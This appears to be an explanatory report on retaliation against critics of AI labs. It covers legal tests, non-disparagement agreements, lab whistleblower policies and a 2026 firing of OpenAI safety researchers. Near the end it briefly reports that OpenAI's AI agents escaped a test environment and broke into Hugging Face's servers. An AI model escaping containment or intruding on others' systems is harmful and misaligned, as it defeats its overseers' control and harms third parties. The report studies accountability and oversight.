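# Retaliation against critics of AI labs, and the protections for people who raise safety concerns

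## What counts as retaliation against a critic of an AI lab?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known, and some laws call such companies "frontier developers". Their own staff, outside testers, academics, journalists and campaign groups criticise them, often over safety issues such as how thoroughly a lab tests a model before release or what it does when something goes wrong. Labs and their allies have sometimes responded in ways that hurt the critic. Whether a response is retaliation depends on why the lab made it. Its legality also depends on many other factors, starting with whether the critic ever worked for the lab.

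In everyday use, retaliation means harming someone for raising a concern or criticism. Legal definitions are narrower. According to *Questions and Answers* from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, a retaliation claim needs evidence that the person did something the law protects, that the employer took a "materially adverse" action, and that retaliation caused the action. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, investigates complaints under 25 whistleblower statutes. It looks for the same elements, but someone involved in the decision must also have known or suspected what the employee had done.

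### An invented case

Suppose an engineer named Ines works at an AI lab. In its published safety policy, the lab promises to spend two weeks before each release testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ines finds out that her colleagues stopped testing after two days. She tells her manager, hears nothing, and writes to the state official who oversees AI safety. Ten days later the lab fires her. Its stated reason is that she forwarded work files to a private email account.

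The dismissal is the adverse action, meaning the harm, but smaller harms count too. Under the test in OSHA's *Retaliation*, a guide for employees, an action counts if it would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. The guide's examples include firing, demotion, mocking people and leaving them out of important meetings. If the lab had kept Ines on but stopped inviting her to the meetings where staff decide on releases, that could qualify. The EEOC applies a similar test and gives examples of harms too petty to count. A court found that a temporary move from an office to a cubicle did not qualify, but the Supreme Court has said that excluding someone from a weekly training lunch can, if the lunches help people advance. The action may happen entirely outside work. It may also count if it fails to deter the employee, because the test is whether it would probably deter a reasonable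 one.

Ines's letter to the official may be a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids punishing her for it. OSHA generally treats a report as protected if the employee had a reasonable, good-faith belief that a violation had occurred or could occur. So Ines would not lose protection merely because the missing test results later turned up on another server.

Now suppose that half of her team had forwarded files home for years and the lab had never objected. The email rule starts to look like a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. A false reason does not prove retaliation by itself. The EEOC's full enforcement guidance allows that an employer may have lied for another reason, such as covering up embarrassing facts, so investigators have to weigh the lie with the rest of the evidence.

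Pavel, a colleague of Ines, has found a mistake in a different test, but he sees what happened to her and tells nobody. This is an example of a chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they saw others punished. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worried about this for decades. Its *Policy Statement for Nuclear Employees Raising Safety Concerns Without Fear of Retaliation* (1996) attributes the effect to fellow workers' perception that speaking up has led to retaliation. Even if the lab had an excellent reason to fire Ines, Pavel might keep quiet if he never learned it. The NRC therefore reminds employers to make clear to all staff that any action against a person who raised a concern had legitimate grounds. It also suggests a "holding period", during which the employer maintains the person's pay and benefits while the dispute is open. The agency acknowledges that not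 every concern is valid, but wants employees to feel free to raise them anyway.

### Insiders, evaluators and external critics

Ines is an insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor of a lab. Labs have the most leverage over insiders because they pay them. A lab can dismiss or demote an insider or give them a bad reference, and it may control money they have already earned. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former staff of AI labs, asked companies not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". For many lab employees, that benefit is company shares.

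A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that a lab allows to test its models or examine its safety practices. Suppose the lab had let in a small testing firm, whose report also mentioned the two-day test. The lab cannot dismiss the firm's staff, but it can refuse them the next model, which leaves them with nothing to test. Other researchers work through ordinary user accounts, but they need the lab's permission too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which scholars wrote at the request of the state's governor, reported that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. Anyone who does it anyway risks a ban or legal action.

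An external critic is a person or group that criticises a lab and has never worked for it. One example is a campaigner who reads the testing firm's report and calls for a public investigation. The lab doesn't pay the campaigner or provide anything else it could take away. It can still sue the campaigner, use a court case to demand their private messages, or tell journalists that they are a front for a competitor.

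An insider can face everything an external critic faces and can also lose a job. For example, the EEOC's list of adverse actions against employees includes filing a lawsuit and making false reports in the media. A former employee who later runs a campaign group also remains an insider, because duties of confidentiality usually outlast the job.

Some tactics used against critics have technical names. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract term that forbids criticism of the company, even when it relies on public information, whereas a confidentiality agreement covers what the company has kept private. Blacklisting means interfering with a person's attempts to find other work. A third-party subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. A SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit that a company files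 more to burden a critic than to win. Labs can also suspend accounts, withdraw early access to models, and publicly attack a critic's funding, motives or competence. Most of these tactics have ordinary uses, such as suspending an account for fraud or issuing a subpoena to get evidence, so using one rarely shows on its own that a lab has retaliated.

### Rebuttal, discipline and conflicts of interest

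If the lab publishes logs that show two full weeks of testing, it has rebutted Ines, not retaliated against her, even if she finds that humiliating. The EEOC draws a comparable line for discrimination complaints. An employer may expose falsehoods in a complaint during the proceedings, but it may not itself penalise the person for taking part. The line is harder to see in public argument, which has no such proceedings. The lab may plainly answer the claim, but spreading falsehoods about the person who made it is not an answer. The EEOC's guidance, as The National Law Review summarised it, lists disparaging a person to others or the media as a possible adverse action. True statements can be legitimate even when they are damaging. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer follows its usual practice for people who leave and gives a former employee an honest bad reference. The EEOC would find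 no retaliation unless the employer gave that reference because of the employee's earlier complaint.

Discipline can also be mistaken for retaliation, but raising a concern does not excuse misconduct. In another EEOC example, an office manager asks on social media for a discrimination lawyer, her managers see the post, and she later loses her job. She cannot prove retaliation, because she had claimed extensive unauthorised overtime and repeatedly broken finance rules that the company enforced against others, and the company had already disciplined her in writing. Likewise, if Ines had posted the lab's model weights online (the numbers that make up a trained model, which others could use to run it), the lab would have a reason to dismiss her unrelated to her complaint about testing.

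Breaches of confidentiality are harder to judge than overtime, since the report may itself be the breach. Ines cannot tell the official about the two-day test without revealing something that the lab regards as secret. One approach is to ask how much the report needed to reveal. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, does this by excusing disclosures that a person reasonably believed necessary to reveal a breach of the law. Hilton and colleagues accepted a similar limit when they agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. On that view, Ines may describe the test schedule but may not release the model's weights.

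Readers should know what interests a critic has, and disclosing them need not be an attack. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The team states on the first page that Klyman took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies in the index, after the scores were settled, and that a co-author independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Bommasani and colleagues want similar openness about whether a lab pays its evaluators and whether it restricts what they may disclose.

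If Ines owns shares in a competitor, the lab may fairly point it out. The shares matter a great deal if her word is the only support for her story, and hardly at all if she has produced the logs. They should have no bearing on whether the lab may punish her, since the European Union's directive treats a reporting person's motives as irrelevant to protection. A lab goes beyond disclosure when it invents a conflict of interest, or when it keeps repeating a real one and never says how long the test ran.

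### Why outside critics need insiders

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but outsiders cannot test models still in development or see most records of safety incidents and of tests that a lab cut short. Hilton and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. California has since enacted a transparency law for frontier AI, but Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that most of the available information about developers' practices is what the developers chose, or were required, to release.

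AI companies have not been releasing more information. Wan and colleagues found that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index, since the team revised many of its questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies had also stopped publishing facts they had disclosed a year earlier. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, no longer gave the computing power and energy it used for training. Companies published many safety test results, but often too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the work, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. In the invented case, the published score might look the same after two days of testing as after two weeks, and the public would need someone like Ines to tell them how long the testing lasted.

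Other industries show a similar dependence. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault. Half made their first report to someone outside it, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside, so insiders' knowledge did tend to reach outsiders. The 90% figure needs some caution, because people mostly reserve the word "whistleblower" for insiders and the lists will reflect that. The two clear exceptions were Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who worked out Bernard Madoff's fraud from the investment returns Madoff reported to clients, and Erin Brockovich, a law-firm clerk who pieced together a case of water pollution from records and residents'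 accounts. Both found evidence that had already left the company. Where a lab's evidence stays on its own servers, frightening the staff also cuts off outside critics, without the lab having to act against them directly.

### Who reports, what, and to whom

Whistleblower laws differ in their details, but the protection they give depends on who made the report, what it was about, and who received it.

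Bommasani and colleagues write that most existing laws cover all of an organisation's employees. They leave it to lawmakers to decide whether to include contractors and other outsiders, since broader coverage could strengthen accountability but might require developers to set up extra reporting channels. Ines easily meets this condition, but it is less certain that the subject of her report qualifies. Many laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and a lab that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Her protection could depend on whether a statute obliges the lab to keep its promise of two weeks. Reporting to a regulator is usually safer than going to a newspaper. The European Union's directive, for example, sets extra conditions for protecting people who go public.

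The European Union's whistleblower directive does not protect the campaigner. Its preamble says that whistleblowers need special protection because they depend economically on the organisation they report, and that "ordinary complainants or citizen bystanders" do not. Besides employees, the directive covers contractors, suppliers, shareholders and job applicants who learned of a breach through their work. A testing firm's staff might therefore qualify, but the position of a researcher with only a user account is less clear. Critics who rely on published documents may also be unprotected, because the preamble excludes information that is already fully in the public domain.

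This reasoning makes less sense for critics of AI labs than for a customer with a grievance, because a lab can seriously harm people it has never employed. An evaluator may need access to models as badly as an engineer needs a salary, and a small campaign group can spend months answering a subpoena. Losing access or answering a subpoena is unlike losing a job, the harm that whistleblower laws chiefly exist to prevent.

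## How do labs' contracts and internal policies limit what staff may say?

A lab has less reason to punish an insider who has already promised to stay quiet. Staff sign confidentiality agreements when they join, and some make further promises when they leave because they would otherwise lose money. These contracts are binding. Labs also have policies that invite staff to raise concerns and forbid retaliation, but it is much less certain that the company is bound by them.

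### What an employee signs on the way out

Suppose Ines, the hypothetical engineer who found that her lab had cut its testing short, resigns. The confidentiality agreement she signed on her first day still bars her from publishing the test logs, but she may call the lab careless or point out a contradiction between two of its published reports.

A non-disparagement agreement would take that freedom away, and Ines has no reason to sign one for nothing. But much of her pay has been equity, a stake in the company that "vests" in instalments as she works. She expects to lose any unvested equity when she leaves. She has already earned the vested part, and at most companies she would keep it.

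At this lab, though, the equity documents she accepted years ago require leavers to sign a "general release" or forfeit even their vested equity. The phrase usually means a waiver of legal claims, so she didn't worry about it. But the release she receives on her last day also contains a lifelong non-disparagement clause and a clause that makes the agreement secret. If she signs, she can't criticise the lab or explain why she doesn't, and outsiders may assume from her silence that she had no complaint.

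### OpenAI's exit documents

OpenAI used terms much like these until May 2024. Piper (2024) first reported them on 17 May in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, shortly after several prominent staff had resigned. The exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Piper added that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

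Vox published a second report on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Departing staff had sixty days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In two cases they had only seven days to decide about sums that could run to millions of dollars. OpenAI also controlled sales of its equity, which did not trade on any exchange. Staff could sell only at events the company organised, and the terms let it exclude people from them. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

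Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, and he estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He risked losing that equity to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, which he would have permanently given up by signing. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining would bind him whether or not he signed.

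The expected cost of refusing depended on how likely OpenAI was to carry out its threat. If Kokotajlo had put the chance at 10%, his expected loss would have been about $200,000, and at 50% it would have been about $1 million. Those averages understate the pressure on someone whose family had most of its wealth in one asset. The threat could therefore keep many people silent even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity.

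OpenAI first told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a nondisparagement agreement. Futurism thought this seemed to contradict Kokotajlo's account of giving up his equity. The two accounts could both be accurate, because Kokotajlo had left only the month before and the company may not yet have acted on a forfeiture he already considered settled.

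On 18 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and said that the company was already changing its exit documents. He apologised for the cancellation provision and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". The second Vox report cast doubt on that, because Altman had signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 that contained the equity provisions, and other senior executives had signed exit papers. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but the terms had reached the company's top executives.

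OpenAI then released most former staff from their non-disparagement obligations, Gizmodo reported, citing Bloomberg. It did not release those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Former staff were all still bound by confidentiality, so those released could criticise OpenAI but not publish internal evidence to support their criticism.

### The reaction from staff, regulators and Anthropic

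Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six withheld their names. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known computer scientists, endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). It asked companies to make four commitments:

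- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

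The fourth request goes much further than the others because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointing to its anonymous hotline and a new safety committee that included board members. A company hotline meets part of the second request, but it does not help someone who wants to go to the public or to an independent expert.

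In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the payments that federal law offers whistleblowers. Such terms would be more serious than a ban on criticism, since they could keep evidence from the government, and securities rules forbid companies to impede reports to the SEC. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The Information also reports that the company has dropped the equity policy. The SEC generally keeps investigations confidential and does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI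 over the complaint, so the allegations remain unresolved in public.

That month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also admitted on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. People who had signed were free to disclose that they had, although some agreements had been unclear about this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic with publicly renouncing the clauses. Anthropic's practice put less pressure on people than OpenAI's had, since severance is usually money on top of what they have already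 earned.

Meta went to arbitration over a non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed when she left. After she wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*, Meta argued that she had breached the agreement. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. The case shows that a company can get such an agreement enforced years later, although the dispute is not about AI safety.

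### What the labs' policies promised in 2026

All five labs in the table below say they forbid retaliation against staff who raise concerns. They differ in how much of the policy outsiders can read and where staff may take concerns. The scores are the Future of Life Institute's average ratings of each policy's quality, out of 10. Some entries rest only on what the company told the institute.

| Lab | Is the policy public? | Anonymous reports | Outside recipients | Score |
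|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only the policy on breaches of its safety framework | Yes, through an outside provider | Regulators; others if internal channels fail, by its own account | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, though Google's code of conduct is | Yes, by its own account | Regulators; others if internal channels fail, by its own account | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with anonymous replies | Government bodies; the press only in limited cases under EU law | 5.4 |
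| Meta | No, only a summary in its code of conduct | Planned for reports on AI risks | Outside agencies; the institute found no protection for going to the press | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards | Regulators, by its own account | 1.0 |

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is the most detailed that outsiders can read. OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published a three-page policy that October. On 12 January 2026, it adopted a thirteen-page version that covers contractors and interns as well as employees (OpenAI, 2026). The policy protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Staff may report to an outside authority, such as Congress or the California Attorney General, without telling the company first. Anonymous hotline users can exchange messages with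 the compliance team, which says it cannot see data that would identify them.

If Ines worked at OpenAI, the company's response would depend on how it classified her report. The policy treats an intentional breach of OpenAI's safety rules as misconduct, which an investigator would look into. The company would aim to acknowledge her report within two business days and update her within 30 days. But the policy also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's published safety policy, as an AI safety concern. For those concerns, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation and has no deadlines. Ines might therefore report that colleagues had broken a rule and be told that the appropriate managers had considered the matter.

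The same document lists media leaks and other unauthorised disclosures to third parties as misconduct that staff should report. Only an appendix for the European Union mentions protection for public disclosure, and only in the limited cases that EU law defines. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI answered "full" when asked whether it protects disclosures to outsiders, including journalists and civil society groups, if internal channels fail. Its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies, which fits the policy better. The policy also doesn't name third-party evaluators among the outside authorities. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

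Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. A separate internal policy covers lawbreaking and other misconduct. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based nonprofit that supports insiders, noted in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that research partners also seem able to use the reporting channel. That would be unusual, since lab policies mostly serve insiders.

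The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises staff a choice of at least two recipients for a report, including a board member if the report concerns the officer who runs the policy. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including ones that the company found unsubstantiated. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must let the person raise such concerns and disclose that the clause exists. These terms address the silence that puzzled outsiders in OpenAI's case, although Anthropic could still use a clause to stop criticism unrelated to safety.

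### How far to trust the ratings

The Future of Life Institute scored each policy on 29 items, drawn mainly from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive. It gave no points where it had no information, so a zero may mean that a company has kept its practice private. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0, and Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5. No company earned points for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation or for measuring how well its system works.

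Anyone can check OpenAI's 5.4 against its published policy, but much of Google's 5.6 rests on a survey response about policies that outsiders can't see. The institute also appears to have made at least one scoring mistake, giving OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting even though OpenAI's policy plainly describes it. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, assuming the institute weights its five categories equally, as the published numbers suggest. The top three companies are therefore too close to rank, but the gap between them and xAI is much larger than any such error.

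A lab may also have a good policy but bad practices. The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined them. Meta scored 0 on exempting safety reports from such agreements, compared with 9 each for Anthropic and Google and 7 for OpenAI.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), based on a close reading of the policy, called it the most comprehensive from any frontier lab and found that it wholly or partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. The group had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI, which said that it was already revising the policy. The policy still gave staff no right of appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It also omitted the monthly progress updates that California law requires for some safety reports. OpenAI may do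 these things in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report cannot tell from the policy.

In July 2025 the initiative began a campaign called "Publish Your Policies", with more than 35 signatories, to get the labs to release these documents. One unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. Anthropic published its partial policy that December, without the scandal that had preceded OpenAI's publication. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since job applicants would want to read the policy before they join and the public relies on xAI's staff to report danger. AIWI argues that such policies contain no trade secrets. OpenAI's thirteen-page policy supports this, since it describes hotlines, committees and deadlines, not how to build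 a model.

### The case for confidentiality

Labs have stronger reasons for keeping other information secret. Anthropic says it may redact its published risk reports for reasons including trade secrets, personal privacy, contracts with other companies, legal limits such as export controls, and public safety. For example, if Ines's tests had shown exactly how to get weapons advice from a model, publishing the results in full might do more damage than the two-day test itself. Competitors could also use a leaked training method, whatever the leaker's motives.

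Anthropic tries to keep these secrets without making outsiders rely entirely on management. It promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. This check works only if employees who notice a misleading redaction feel safe saying so. In some cases, Anthropic will also give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments. The reviewer may criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct but may not reveal confidential details.

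These reasons do little to justify a non-disparagement agreement, because a confidentiality agreement already protects the secrets. A non-disparagement agreement is easier to justify when a company and a former employee are settling a dispute and both want to stop arguing in public. OpenAI says it now uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides have agreed to them. A mutual promise is fairer than the old exit terms, but it can still keep a safety concern from the public, so an exception like Anthropic's matters a great deal.

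### Can staff enforce a promise that the company can change?

In the United States, OpenAI staff probably cannot enforce the promises in the company's internal policy by relying on the policy alone. Most work "at will", so the company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it says so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. OpenAI's policy does not establish that its promises bind the company beyond what statutes already require. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that staff who lose their jobs could lose lucrative future payouts. OpenAI's retreat in 2024 protected vested equity, but a dismissed employee can still forfeit unvested equity.

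Companies change these policies, sometimes quickly. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offered no anonymous reporting and that managers had to approve an investigation before it began. By November its answers had improved on both points. But xAI now listed only violations of law as concerns the policy covered, whereas it had earlier also listed credible safety concerns and pressure to suppress them. In July xAI had said that the policy expressly prohibited dismissal and lawsuits as forms of retaliation, but in November it ticked "none of the above". Different staff may have filled in the two forms, and because xAI has not published the policy, outsiders cannot tell whether its employees lost protection or somebody answered carelessly.

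Anthropic has made such changes easier to see. Its board must approve amendments to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic must also publish the new text by the date it takes effect, with a log of the differences. These rules make it harder to change the policy quietly, but the company can still change it. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 of the policy for weakening an earlier commitment to pause development. The policy also contains the promise about non-disparagement, which Anthropic could remove through the same procedure.

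A published policy can help an employee in court, because a company that ignored its own procedure may find it harder to argue that a dismissal was routine. An individual agreement gives stronger protection. A former OpenAI employee with a written release from a non-disparagement clause can show it to a judge, and the company can't withdraw it by changing its policy. Staff who want the same security when they report safety concerns need it written into their contracts or into law.

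## When a lab fires someone who raised safety concerns, how can one tell why?

A law against retaliation helps a dismissed employee only if she can show why the lab dismissed her, and the lab holds most of the evidence. American law deals with this by dividing the burden of proof between the two sides. These rules also help in thinking about dismissals that never reach a court.

### What each side has to prove

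A retaliation claim has four elements: a protected act, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a causal link between the act and the adverse action. The causal link is usually the hardest to prove, because an employer may have several reasons for a dismissal and will mention only those that look legitimate.

Laws differ over how large a part the complaint must have played in the firing. Someone who sues for retaliation under the main federal law on workplace discrimination has to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained, which lawyers call "but-for" causation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, an employee has to show only that her report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the decision. The employer can still win if it proves by "clear and convincing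 evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. That standard is higher than the usual civil one of being more likely true than not.

The US Supreme Court applied this test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had told his manager that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, saying it was cutting costs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jurors had not had to decide whether UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Murray did not need to prove such intent. Even if a manager felt no hostility, and perhaps thought the whistleblower would be happier elsewhere, the whistleblower would still have lost his job for reporting. Proving a case can still take a long time. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012,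 and in 2025 the appeals court set the verdict aside again, this time because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, uses the same two steps for claims under its general whistleblower law. They appear in section 1102.6 of the state's Labor Code, and the California Supreme Court explained them in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his manager had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy back unsold stock. He reported this to an ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him for missing his sales targets. Some courts had required employees to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, but the California Supreme Court rejected that test for these claims. Lawson could win even if he had missed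 his targets, as long as his reports contributed to the dismissal and PPG could not prove it would have dismissed him anyway.

Suppose that Ines did forward work files to her private email account and that the lab's rules forbade it. Under the older test, that violation might be enough to defeat her case. Under California's test, she could produce a message in which a manager mentioned her letter to the state official while discussing whether to fire her. The lab would then have to prove that it would have fired her over the files even if she had never sent the letter. It would probably fail if it had only warned five other engineers it caught doing the same thing, and probably succeed if it had fired all five.

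### Evidence of the real reason

Employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a complaint, so both sides usually argue from circumstances.

| Evidence | Favours retaliation | Favours ordinary discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The dismissal came days or weeks after the complaint | The employer had started the process before the complaint |
| Reasons given | Vague, or only spoken | Specific, and in writing at the time |
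| Consistency | The explanation changed when someone challenged it | The explanation stayed the same and fits the records |
| Treatment of others | Colleagues who broke the same rule without complaining kept their jobs | The employer dismissed non-critics for the same thing |
| Start of the investigation | Managers went looking for faults in the person who complained | A separate event prompted it, and it covered everyone with access |

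Timing is the easiest evidence to see from outside, and people tend to make too much of it. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court said that an employee who relies on timing alone must show that the employer acted "very close" in time to learning of the complaint, and that a gap of twenty months suggested no causation at all. It added that going ahead with an existing plan is not evidence of retaliation. Even a short gap may mean little for safety staff at an AI lab, because raising concerns is part of their work and almost any dismissal will come soon after one.

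How the lab treated other employees is better evidence, because it comes closest to showing what the lab would have done if the person had kept quiet. Outsiders seldom see this, since companies keep disciplinary records private. An employee can demand those records by suing, but not by arguing her case in the press.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let outside researchers look into the incident for six days. They came from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

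OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around 1 October. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager whom the researchers credit with coining "pacing", a term for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand staff of top AI companies had signed an open letter calling for pacing. All three had campaigned within OpenAI to keep the workings of its models visible and to let outsiders examine them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026).

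OpenAI apparently began investigating the three researchers after a press leak. On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model with a design said to improve its performance while making its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked details of the design. That month its security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This account comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Wall Street Journal.

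OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. Bloomberg, however, reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A model's design and the computer systems it runs on are separate secrets, so OpenAI may have been worried about both, or one of the reports may be imprecise.

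OpenAI also had a reason to be nervous that was unrelated to these researchers. Weeks earlier, authorities had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a meeting room that executives used.

### What the researchers and OpenAI said

On 8 October, each of the three reported hearing a different reason. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that talking to METR "was my job", and that the only reason anyone gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing.

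Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets. He denied sharing any intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual". He invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did. She also wrote that former colleagues were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

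That day they published a four-page letter to the company's safety leadership. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the recipients as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers denied giving The Information its story about Astra or doing anything improper with METR. They spent most of the letter on the future, urging OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring, to honour its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company, and to let its safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

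OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

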